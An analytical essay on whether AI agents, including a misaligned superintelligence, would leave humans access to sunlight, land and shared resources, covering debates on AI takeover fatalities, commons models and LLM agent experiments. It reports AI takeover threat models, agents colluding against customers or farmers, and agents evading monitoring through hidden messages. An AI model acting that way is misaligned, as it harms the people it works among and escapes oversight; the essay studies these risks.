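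π*r*²/(4π*d*²) = (*r*/2*d*)².

With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this comes to 4.5 parts in ten billion. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years. If the agents left a gap for Earth all that time, they would lose about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 2.3 years.

The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. If the collectors could not turn aside as Earth passed, the agents would have to leave open a whole band around the Sun. The band would take up *r*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000, which is nearly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap.

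Heat is a bigger problem. Almost all the energy the collectors absorbed would eventually leave them as infrared radiation. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). Earth would receive its usual sunlight through the gap and about as much energy again as infrared from the swarm. That is roughly the extra heat that thirteen doublings of humanity's energy use would produce, far more than crops could survive. The agents would also have to direct their waste heat away from Earth or shade the planet from it. This would be a small job for anyone able to enclose the Sun, but they would have to do it deliberately and keep it up.

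### Why a low price does not produce a gift

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares the agents to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who had about $170 billion in 2024. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing the loss, but he won't. The stranger couldn't count on selling him a biscuit for $77 either, because Arnault can buy biscuits for less elsewhere, and comparative advantage doesn't mean he has to pay more.

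Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system does not guarantee that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. An agent with a use for all the Sun's light would have slightly less of it if it left a gap for Earth, and unless it cares about something on Earth, it has no reason to accept even that loss. He is answering only the claim, made by some people who favour rapid AI development, that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth, and that humans would therefore be safe even if the agents cared nothing for them.

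He adds that if agents did care about humans, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that strikes Earth. Crops store only about 1% of the light that falls on them, so growing the food would take perhaps a hundred times as much, still less than a thousandth of Earth's sunlight.

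The comparison with Arnault assumes that the agents are indifferent to humans, and several LessWrong readers objected to that assumption. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 at issue, so it would have been correct to predict that he would spare a little for others. But Arnault chooses where his donations go, and he is unlikely to choose a stranger who needs $77.

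Another reader objected that humans already have the sunlight, so they wouldn't be asking for a gift. He imagined that Arnault had seized a company earning its founder $77 a year and built it into one earning $170 billion. The founder now asks to keep the $77 so that he won't starve. Most people would expect Arnault to agree, and this comparison is closer to what humans would be asking for. But it is persuasive because Arnault is human and would probably feel some obligation to a man he had dispossessed, which an agent that gave humans no weight would not feel.

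### Whether slight concern would be enough

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that a superintelligence truly indifferent to humans would kill everyone, because it could use the energy stored in living things as well as the Sun's, and because people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an agent that cared even slightly about humans might behave quite differently.

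Christiano guessed that an agent would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by not sparing humans, so even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more. Humanity's income is about $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Humanity spends far more than that each year on things that do it no material good, such as protecting wild places and respecting gods people don't believe in. Another commenter gave a similar answer to Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence, arguing that several AI guards for each human would not use much more energy than the humans themselves.

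Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would devote to helping whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. He puts humanity's kindness above a millionth and sees no good reason to be confident that an AI's would be under a trillionth. An AI's preferences will probably be a jumble, like human ones, and using so little of its resources this way would hardly put it at a competitive disadvantage. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care slightly about the civilisation that made it, but not a chance as low as 10%.

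Humans are the only example he has, which is weak evidence. Soares's main objection is that getting an AI to care even a little about humans, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reconsiders its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. An AI with some leftover fondness for people might prefer an improved version of them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he compares this to humans who decide to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals. They would keep something they called a forest, but it might have little in common with the original.

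Soares also doubts that "what people want" is definite enough to protect them. An agent that granted wishes might let people ruin themselves, and it is unclear whether satisfying a baby's preferences means letting it grow up. Christiano answered that ordinary kindness doesn't require a theory of what people want. Someone who tries to help and finds that the recipients hate it will usually try something else. This seems right for outcomes that people would consider as bad as death, since the agent only has to listen to people's objections. Soares conceded that a misaligned AI might be more likely than he had thought to keep humans alive but alter them.

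Much of this does not determine whether the farmers keep access to the river. An agent could listen to them, keep them all alive and well, and still use the river for cooling.

### What agents would lose by waiting

The agents would probably lose more from delay than from sharing sunlight. An industry that doubled every year or two would overheat Earth long before anyone finished a Dyson swarm, so keeping humans alive might mean slowing down. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks it would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and would reduce the resources that the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

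Waiting a month would lose the agents very little because they would have so long to use their resources. A month is one part in 60 billion of the Sun's remaining life. As the universe expands, waiting would also put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but only a tiny proportion of them.

A billionth of everything the agents will ever own can be a large part of what they own now. Before they have much industry in space, Earth is nearly all they have, and humans farm about a third of its land. Agents that kept off the farmland would have about two-thirds of the land to use, and if their use of land doubled every year, they would run out about seven months sooner. Sparing the farmland is a small sacrifice only for agents that expect to leave Earth and don't mind waiting.

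Even for such an agent, whether slight concern for humans is enough to spare them a share depends on how the agent weighs that concern against what it would give up. One agent might set aside a billionth of whatever it owns for humans, as a rich family might give away a fixed share of its income. It could then spare them anything that made up less than a billionth of its holdings. Another might weigh humans against the stars it would have to give up, however small a fraction of its holdings those were.

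A reader of the Redwood Research notes described an agent of this second type, which loses 1 unit of utility for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it puts to its own use. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, so it would be willing to leave a gap in its collection of one star's light. But if 10²⁰ stars are within its reach, a very rough figure, and sparing humans requires giving up a billionth of them, the agent would let everybody die rather than lose 100 billion stars, about as many as there are in our galaxy. To save them, it would have to value each person at more than 12 stars. Christiano's argument needs an agent whose concern for humans grows with its wealth, but an agent can care slightly about humans without caring more as it gets richer.

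### What exactly would be spared

The resources AI agents would give up depend on how they spare humans. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most, although Greenblatt thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of the agents' eventual resources. Moving people into shelters and letting industry destroy the living world outside would take less. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers, known as uploading, would take even less, perhaps around a trillionth.

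Only preserving the environment would keep natural resources open to humans. If agents moved people into shelters, people would rely on them for food and water and have no river or field of their own. If agents uploaded human minds, those minds would need only computers and electricity, which the agents would control. An agent willing to use a trillionth of its resources for humans, but not a billionth, might keep every uploaded mind running while closing off every natural resource on Earth.

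An AI agent could also preserve an environment without leaving it open to humans. If it valued the valley's forest more than it valued the villagers, it could protect the trees and keep the villagers out, as governments have sometimes done when creating national parks.

Greenblatt's best-known figures are about human survival if misaligned AIs took over. He guesses that about 50% of the people then living would die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, other than by buying it from humans in deals that the AIs mostly keep. The figures therefore don't cover agents that peacefully outbid farmers for land. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

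Greenblatt gives industrial expansion a 15% chance of killing everyone. AIs that wanted to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, add about 4%. If expansion did not cause extinction, he gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of doing so, because killing people might help the AIs win. These add up to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected share of people killed to about 51% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

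Much depends on his guess of an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that a small motive would be enough at 80%, which makes the combined chance about 70%. The reader who proposed the agent with the stars accepted most of the reasoning but put the chance of a small motive at no more than 10–15%, which lowers the combined chance to about 10%. Nobody can currently measure the chance of a small motive, so the 50% and 25% are best read as one informed researcher's guesses.

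Part of Greenblatt's 85% comes from the possibility that outside parties, such as aliens the AIs might meet one day, might pay to have humans kept alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human minds to sell to such buyers, but that would not leave natural resources open to humans.

Greenblatt doesn't separately estimate the chance that humans keep their natural resources after a takeover, but it must be lower than the chance that they survive, because he counts people in shelters and people who agree to be uploaded as survivors.

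### Agents that are in a hurry

All these estimates of a small loss assume a patient agent. Let δ be the agent's annual discount factor. If sparing humans delays all the agent's plans by a month, it loses a fraction 1 − δ^(1/12) of the value it places on them.

| Yearly discount factor | Loss from a month's delay | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.4% | 5% |
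| 0.5 | 5.6% | 50% |

If an agent discounts the future by about 5% a year (a discount factor of 0.95), a month's delay reduces the value of its payoff by about 0.4%, which is roughly four million times a billionth. The reduction would be a billionth or less only if the agent valued a payoff next year within about one part in 80 million of the same payoff today. Few human investors would call a 5% discount rate impatient. Greenblatt describes concern for humans worth more than a thousandth of an AI's resources as large, and gives it a probability of perhaps 30%. An agent that discounted at 5% would accept a month's delay only if its concern were worth about four thousandths of its resources.

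Impatience in AI agents can also benefit humans. In the test based on Thompson's model, an impatient agent had less reason to start a conquest. According to the Redwood Research notes, an impatient AI also has more reason to accept a deal with humans now. But once an impatient agent controls the valley, it has more reason than a patient one to clear it quickly.

A race has much the same effect, even on perfectly patient agents. Suppose two equally strong agents each double their industry every year and expect to divide the rest of the solar system in proportion to their strength. If one stops for a month to move people out of danger, it ends up 94% as strong as its rival. Its share falls from 50% to 48.6%, so it loses about 3% of what it would have had. If industry doubled every month, its share would fall to a third. If the stronger agent took everything, the one that paused might lose all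 it had.

If both agents had stopped for the month, neither would have fallen behind, and each would have lost less than a billionth. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a few days' lead would add almost nothing to the total the AIs could collect but could decide which of them gets it. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources because he thinks one AI could quickly pull ahead and end them. That would remove the pressure to hurry, but the farmers would then depend on what that one AI cared about.

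Racing also limits what a well-meaning agent can achieve alone. It can build and defend shelters, although this will slow it down, but it can't preserve Earth's climate, because its rivals' waste heat would warm the valley just as much as its own. An agent that held back alone would fall behind and the crops would still die, so even one that would gladly pay a billionth to save the valley might spend the money on shelters instead.

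## Whether AI agents can share a resource without ruining it

Besides causing damage through waste heat, competing agents could together pump an aquifer dry or fish a lake empty without any of them wanting that result. For humans, this can be as bad as being denied access. If the aquifer runs dry, farmers' wells fail, even though no agent meant them harm and every farmer still has a legal right to the water.

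Overuse shrinks some resources, such as groundwater, fish and timber, but not all of them. Solar panels that cover the valley today do not reduce tomorrow's sunlight.

### How open fishing empties a lake

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace economists' standard model of a shared resource to two works from 1954. Their own experiment with a shared energy reserve uses the model's growth curve. In the 1954 works, the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why fishing open to everyone earns no profit, and the biologist Milner Schaefer described how fish stocks regrow.

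Let *X* be the stock of fish and *K* the most that the lake can hold. The stock grows by *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*) a year, where *r* sets the speed. Growth is fastest when the stock is half of *K*, and slow when few fish are left to breed or the lake is nearly full. Boats that put in a total effort of *E* catch *qEX* fish, where *q* measures how easy the fish are to catch, so the same effort brings in less as fish become scarce. A fish sells for *p*, and a unit of effort costs *c*.

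Each unit of effort therefore earns a profit of *pqX* − *c*. If anyone may fish, new boats keep arriving until this profit reaches zero, at a stock of *c*/(*pq*). With *r* = 0.5, *K* = 100, *q* = 0.01, *p* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the stock falls to 20. The boats then catch 8 fish a year with 40 units of effort and make no profit. A single owner would keep 60 fish in the lake. Half as much effort would then catch 12 fish a year at a cost of 4, for a profit of 8.

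If AI agents with robot boats cut *c* tenfold, to 0.02, open access would leave a stock of 2 and a yearly catch of about 1. A single owner would keep 51 fish and earn 12. Cheaper fishing depletes an open-access stock further, but it also raises the profit that agents could share if they prevented this.

Most real cases lie between one owner and unlimited entry. If *n* agents share the lake, nobody else can enter, and each chooses the steady effort that maximizes its own profit given the others' efforts, the stock settles at *K* − (*K* − *c*/(*pq*)) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

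| Who fishes | Stock at *c* = 0.2 | Total profit | Stock at *c* = 0.02 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 60 | 8 | 51 | 12 |
| 4 agents | 36 | 5.1 | 22 | 7.7 |
| 64 agents | 21 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Anyone | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Four agents that make no agreement at all still earn almost two-thirds of what a single owner would. Sixty-four of them earn 6%.

Even a single owner may strip the lake if it can earn more elsewhere. A fish left in the water is an investment, and its return is the extra growth it adds, *r*(1 − 2*X*/*K*) a year. Leaving aside the cost of fishing, the owner keeps the stock at which this return equals *ρ*, the rate it could earn on other investments. That stock is (*K*/2)(1 − *ρ*/*r*). If *ρ* is 5%, the owner keeps 45 fish. An agent whose other holdings doubled every two years (*ρ* of about 35%) would keep 15. If they doubled every year, it would immediately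 catch every fish worth catching. Many forests regrow by only a few per cent a year, so an agent in a fast-growing economy would have reason to fell them even if it had no rivals.

### Language models around a simulated lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models in a simulation of this kind called GovSim. Five copies of a model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and talk, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. The five agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month forever. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish die out. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, follow the same arithmetic.

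Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and counted a run as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, achieved this in 8 of its 15 runs, or 53%. Most of the smaller models never did, and several emptied the lake in the first month. Each agent in those runs ended up with 20 tons, but would have got 120 if they had all shown restraint.

Those models are long out of date, but the changes that helped or hurt them are still of interest. When the researchers stopped the better models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. When they told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as a kind of moral reasoning, based on what would happen if everybody did the same. But telling the agents this also gave them the answer to a calculation that many of them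 got wrong, so the improvement may have had little to do with morality.

The researchers also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

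In the July 2026 energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used newer models and allowed no conversation. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared the reserve for 24 rounds, without knowing when the run would end. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours more per round than they produced. The main conditions differed only in how fast the reserve could refill, with a maximum of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round. Even at the slower rates, the agents could have preserved the reserve by switching off some appliances or contributing surplus power during the day.

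All three models kept the reserve healthy, or very nearly so, as long as its best rate matched their needs. At a best rate of 9.17, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Because they had kept up their early supply by depleting the reserve, they then had to use the public grid, drawing more than 90% of that grid power in the second half of the run. Telling the models to reason harder cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level, where the reserve refills fastest, from 46% to 10%, but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

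Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what four selfish but competent users would do. If these users valued each round's gains 95% as much as the previous round's, they would preserve the reserve without any agreement. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore did not cause the failure. The models behaved like impatient users, though the researchers caution that planning poorly or misunderstanding how the reserve refills could have produced the same pattern.

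### Larger groups and more capable agents

In the fishery model, more agents mean a smaller stock. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found the same in simulated populations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that served either the agent itself or the whole group, and then turn them into code. In the resource game, the code chose between a restrained and an intensive harvest each round. The stock never shrank if everyone held back, but it was gone after one round if everyone harvested intensively.

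The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of users who earned more. When agents played in groups of 4, total earnings settled at 91% of the possible range. In groups of 64, they settled at 15%, and only 19% of users still asked their agents to serve the group. Selfish users in large groups earned more than their neighbours, so others copied them. Some small groups happened to contain only cooperators, and these did so well that cooperation could spread too.

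Other experiments suggest that more capable agents can do worse together, but these concern crowding, a different problem. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents decide each round whether to use a service with only a few places, such as a charging station. He compared agents that flipped weighted coins with agents that ran different language models, learned from experience and formed groups. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded the service least. When there were places for more than about 60%, the most sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it. Agents that learn from the same history tend to make the same choice, and three agents arriving together would overload a service with two places but fit within one with four.

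Johnson's language models were tiny by current standards, the largest with 410 million parameters, and they only predicted the next number in a list of past attendances. The coin-flippers were only a calculation, and their coins were weighted to match a capacity that the other agents never saw. Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. With a single place available, one type of agent won 84% of rounds even though the service overloaded in about 92% of them. But agents also scored a point for staying away from an overloaded service, so this type must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away, which gave them nothing from the resource.

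*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a similar game with commercial models. With four agents and two places, larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the service in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing by fair coin flip would have overloaded it in 31%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned to the agents. In a version with three agents and one place, cautious agents overloaded the service in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

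These results are a weak guide to how agents would share the lake. Identical agents at a charging station have to act differently, because some must go while others wait, but at a lake they all have to hold back, so thinking alike could even help them. A charging station also recovers as soon as the crowd leaves, whereas an overfished lake may take years.

### Punishment and contracts

Human groups often protect a shared resource by punishing members who take too much, but it is not clear that this works on language models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied seven agents that paid into a common fund. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each round, agents could also join a group whose members could spend one token to take three from another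 member as punishment, or to give another member one as a reward.

In an earlier experiment of the same design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed a similar 18.7, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, contributed only 5.4. Both models are now old. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas Llama agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment.

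*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a newer comparison, is less encouraging. It reports that an option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents. Agents that had just been punished were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next round. An institution that disciplines people may therefore fail with models, even though they learned from human writing. This may not carry over to an agent with goals of its own, because losing money or computing power would matter to it in a way that losing tokens did not matter to these models.

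Contracts and mediators were the most effective of four ways of encouraging cooperation tested in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covered six models and four games. A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for every player who lets it decide. Without any of the four methods, the models chose the selfish option throughout. Playing repeatedly with the same partner made them more cooperative, but much of this effect disappeared when partners changed.

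Their version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why a contract works. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose they sign a contract that makes anyone who doesn't cooperate pay the other player 1.5.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
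| Don't cooperate | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 (the payments cancel) |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Neither has to be kind or patient, or know anything about the other's character.

Tewolde and colleagues also let the more successful models spread through a population, much as Willis and colleagues did with strategies. Cooperation became more common under these mechanisms, whereas it had largely disappeared among the anonymous agents in groups of 64. Whether competition between agents favours restraint or greed therefore depends on the rules. In these games, however, the software collects every payment, while agents on a real lake would need someone who could make the strongest of them pay.

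### What small games show about lasting agents

Some of the failures in these experiments were mistakes. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, the models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The models that were best at working out how much they could sustainably catch also kept the fish population alive longest. More capable agents will make fewer such errors, and a superintelligence is unlikely to deplete a lake because it miscounted the fish.

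Other failures come from incentives, which intelligence does not remove. Every boat owner in Gordon's fishery knows what is happening to the stock and still has no reason to stop fishing. The number of users, the speed of regrowth and whether there is an enforceable agreement matter more for predicting how capable agents would treat a resource than how a language model played a resource-sharing game last year.

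The agents in the experiments also got their goals from a prompt and kept them for a few dozen rounds. An agent that expected to need an aquifer for a century would have more reason to protect it. The calculation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is a better guide to such an agent than the models' behaviour, and it suggests that four patient users could share a reserve without any agreement. But that reserve refilled quickly. For an aquifer that takes centuries to refill, agents would need to be far more patient, and their other investments would have to grow very slowly.

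Most of the 2026 experiments also used small, cheap versions of models, and Willis and colleagues asked for little reasoning to limit costs, so the results don't show what the strongest models would do. They are useful evidence about assistants that firms might deploy today, particularly in large numbers and without a way to talk to one another, but they show very little about agents with stable goals of their own.

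*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to harvest, and proposes a simulation in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool. A valley that humans share with much stronger agents would resemble that simulation more than it would resemble five equal fishermen sharing a lake.

### Why AI agents might do better than people

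AI agents would have some advantages over human fishermen. The most obvious is cheap monitoring, since they could put a meter on every pump and track every boat from the air.

In the fishery model, if four agents agree to fish like a single owner, each puts in 5 units of effort and earns 2 a year. If one secretly cheats, its best choice is 12.5 units. The stock then falls from 60 to 45, the cheat earns 3.1, and the others earn 1.25 each. If the sensors always caught the cheat, a yearly fine of a little over 1.1 would remove the incentive. If they caught it one year in ten, the fine would have to be more than 11, which exceeds the lake's total yearly profit. The agreement raises that total from 5.1 to 8, so the agents could spend up to 2.9 a year on monitoring and still gain. At the lower fishing cost, they could spend up to 4.3.

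Credible promises are another advantage. An agent could hand control of its boats to a program that all the others had read. Willis and colleagues had their models write fixed strategies partly so that people could inspect them and reject dangerous ones before use. Agents might inspect one another's strategies in the same way. If they could also inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they could make more credible promises than any human could.

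However, a short program is much easier to read than the large neural network that wrote it, which nobody can yet read reliably. Agents in the agreement might also make secret deals. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Australian government commissioned, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list as one possible failure that agents evade monitoring through hidden messages. They also warn that when agents from many organisations interact, things can go wrong that no single organisation can control.

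The number of agents is the greater difficulty. Agents can copy themselves, so an agreement among four of them may soon have to bind four thousand. It must also bind newcomers who never signed it, and in GovSim a single greedy newcomer did considerable damage. There would also be little time to react, because a fleet of cheap robots could empty a lake before anyone had agreed on a penalty.

AI agents could plausibly manage a shared resource better than people do if they are few, can check one another's promises and can keep outsiders from using it. Large crowds of anonymous agents would probably do worse than people, because they would have the same incentive to overuse the resource and could harvest it at a much lower cost.

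### Cooperation that leaves humans out

If the agents succeed, the benefit to humans depends on whether they may still use what the agents have saved. Suppose AI boats on the lake cost 0.02 per unit of effort, while human boats still cost 0.2. A human boat breaks even only when the stock is at least 20. Under open access, the agents fish the stock down to 2, so human crews give up long before the lake is empty, even though no law keeps them off it.

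If the agents cooperate like a single owner, the stock stays at 51, and a human boat could make a profit of 0.31 on every unit of effort, so human crews would want to come back. But every fish they caught would reduce what the agents earn by limiting their own catch. The agents would therefore have a reason to keep the crews away, which they wouldn't have if the lake were empty.

Humans might still benefit as bystanders. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, a 2026 paper on teams of language models, describes a game in which ten players in two groups draw on one pool and can punish only members of their own group. A player gains 1 for each unit he takes. Each unit left in the pool triples and is split equally among all ten players, so if the groups are the same size, it is worth 1.5 to each group. A group that cared only about its own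 members would therefore make them hold back, and the other group would gain just as much without doing anything.

In the valley, an agreement among agents to stop draining the aquifer could benefit farmers in this way. But if the five players in one group could shut the other group out and keep the full return, each unit they left behind would be worth 3 to them instead of 1.5. Agents that had already built sensors and patrols to police one another could probably exclude the farmers with little extra effort.

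The agents would also set limits to suit themselves. A data centre can use water too salty for crops, so an agreement that kept enough water in the ground might still let the wells turn brackish.

Agents can also cooperate against humans. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite simulated markets in which language-model agents colluded or divided the market among themselves without being told to. Sellers who do this cooperate at their customers' expense. Agents able to agree on how much water to pump could also agree on what to charge farmers for it. A farmer who dug his own well to avoid the price would be an outsider, like the greedy newcomer in GovSim, and the agents would have good reason to stop him.

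## When keeping others out stops being worth the cost

AI agents that had agreed to protect an aquifer would have a reason to keep farmers away from it. But keeping people out takes fences, patrols or lawyers, and these can cost more than the losses they prevent. In his theory of property, the economist Harold Demsetz used this comparison to explain why owners start excluding people, and it also helps explain when they stop.

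### Beavers in Labrador

A hunter on land open to all, like the herder on Hardin's pasture, bears little of the loss he causes. *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) calls such side effects externalities and argues that property makes people take them into account. An owner who spares a beaver can expect to find its young on his land next year. But someone has to mark and watch the boundary and deal with trespassers. Demsetz therefore argues that property rights develop when the gain from making people bear the effects of their actions exceeds the cost of arranging it. He expected this to happen mainly when a new technology or market changed what things were worth.

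His main case was the Innu, whom writers then called the Montagnais, around Quebec. The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock had found no sign of private hunting land in Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s. People hunted mostly for food, so overhunting mattered little. Then European traders made furs valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, groups were claiming areas about two leagues square, at first only temporarily. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking their grounds by cutting their crests into trees. By the middle of the century, the territories were fairly stable. Some families hunted a different quarter of their land each year and kept a tract in the centre as a reserve.

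No such property developed on the southwestern plains. The animals there had little commercial value until Europeans brought cattle, and they wandered too widely for a hunter to keep them inside a boundary. Demsetz also considered farmers who had to leave a worn-out field for several years to recover. Guarding it then would have taken effort and produced no crop.

The history is more complicated than Demsetz's account. *Savagery, civilization, and property IV* (2018), a post on a legal history blog, points out that he relied on two anthropologists who disagreed. Frank Speck believed that families had held territories before Europeans arrived, which contradicts Demsetz. Leacock agreed with Demsetz about the timing, but she was a Marxist who thought that colonial trade had corrupted a communist society. Morantz (2018), in *Foreword*, a review of the dispute, writes that scholars now agree that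 the territories are "old". Her own evidence includes a trader's 1745 note about trespass. The fur trade was well established by then, so the note cannot show that the territories came first. For this reason, she also relies on how widespread they were. She adds that the leaders of Cree hunting groups were closer to stewards than to private owners.

The theory's account of exclusion costs has held up better. According to Morantz, hunters further north who followed migrating caribou had no family territories, as Demsetz would have predicted.

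Even where hunters had territories, higher prices could still lead to depletion. In *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, Carlos and Lewis (1999) compared three Hudson's Bay Company posts. Around Fort Churchill, where the company was the only buyer, it paid hunters little more as European prices rose, and beaver stocks held up. Around Fort Albany and York Factory, French competition drove up what hunters were paid, and stocks fell. In an encyclopedia article, Carlos and Lewis report that Fort Albany took in roughly 19,000 beaver skins a year between 1700 and 1720, but only 3,600 in 1770.

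They blame this partly on a custom that limited how far a group could exclude outsiders. Outsiders could not take furs for trade from another group's territory, but they could hunt there for food, and even kill beaver. According to one account, a starving man could eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. The custom protected everyone against a bad winter, but a hunter who spared a beaver might not find it there the next year. The custom shows that a society can close a resource to commerce while keeping it open to hungry people.

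Other critics accept Demsetz's comparison of gains and costs but ask who acts on it. Banner (2002), in *Transitions between Property Regimes*, notes the objection that the theory doesn't explain how one set of rules replaces another, even though the change is likely to be costly. Wyman, in *Reconsidering the Evolution of Private Property*, describes how slowly politics can move. The United States took control of fisheries up to 200 miles from its shore in 1976 but was slow to introduce tradable catch quotas.

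An AI agent that controlled the valley could weigh its own gain against its own cost and close the forest the same day, without having to persuade a legislature. It would consider the farmers' losses only if the farmers could make it bear them.

### Barbed wire on the American plains

In Labrador the resource became more valuable, whereas on the American plains it became cheaper to keep others out. At first, many farmers on the plains legally owned their fields but could not keep other people's cattle out. American law had traditionally required farmers to fence cattle out, and the plains had little wood for fences. Some places made cattle owners liable for the damage instead, but this seems to have had little effect.

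*Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck, 2010) puts the cost of wooden fence in Iowa in 1871 at $0.91 to $1.31 a rod (about five metres). Barbed wire cost $0.60 a rod in 1874 and less than $0.30 in 1885. A square homestead of 160 acres needs 640 rods of fence, so the cost of enclosing it fell from about $580–840 in 1871 to less than $200 in 1885.

Hornbeck compared counties with almost no woodland, where wire saved the most, with counties that had enough wood to manage without it. Between 1880 and 1900, the share of farmland that farmers had improved rose by 19 percentage points more in the counties with the least wood. Their crop productivity also rose by 23% more in the 1880s. All of that increase came from crops that cattle could damage, rather than from hay. This makes it unlikely that the gains came from better farming that happened to arrive at the same time as the wire, although cheap fences also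 helped farmers manage their own animals.

Farmers and ranchers put up fences, some of them illegal, and people who had used the open range cut them. The fence-cutting wars lasted until the late 1880s. A cheap way to enforce existing claims was enough to end the open range, even without a change in land ownership.

### Running the rule backwards

Demsetz's comparison can be written for a single owner. Let *V* be what a resource yields the owner in a year if nobody else uses it, *λ* the share of that yield that outsiders would take or spoil, and *E* the yearly cost of keeping them out. If the owner cannot charge for entry, exclusion pays when

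*λV* > *E*.

The owner will therefore stop excluding people if the resource loses enough value, if guarding it takes enough money or effort, or if other people's use takes almost nothing from the owner. *λ*, which measures how much that use takes from the owner, is close to 1 for cattle in a wheat field and close to 0 for a walker on a moor. If the owner can charge for entry, the fees count as a further gain from exclusion.

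Reopening is also harder than closing because a fence, once built, is cheap to keep. Suppose a fence costs 100 to build and 2 a year to maintain, and the owner could earn 5% a year on the money elsewhere. The fence then costs him 7 a year, 5 in lost earnings and 2 in maintenance, so he builds it only if outsiders would take more than 7 a year. After that, he maintains it as long as they would take more than 2. If they would take 4, he keeps a fenced pasture closed even though he would not fence an identical open one.

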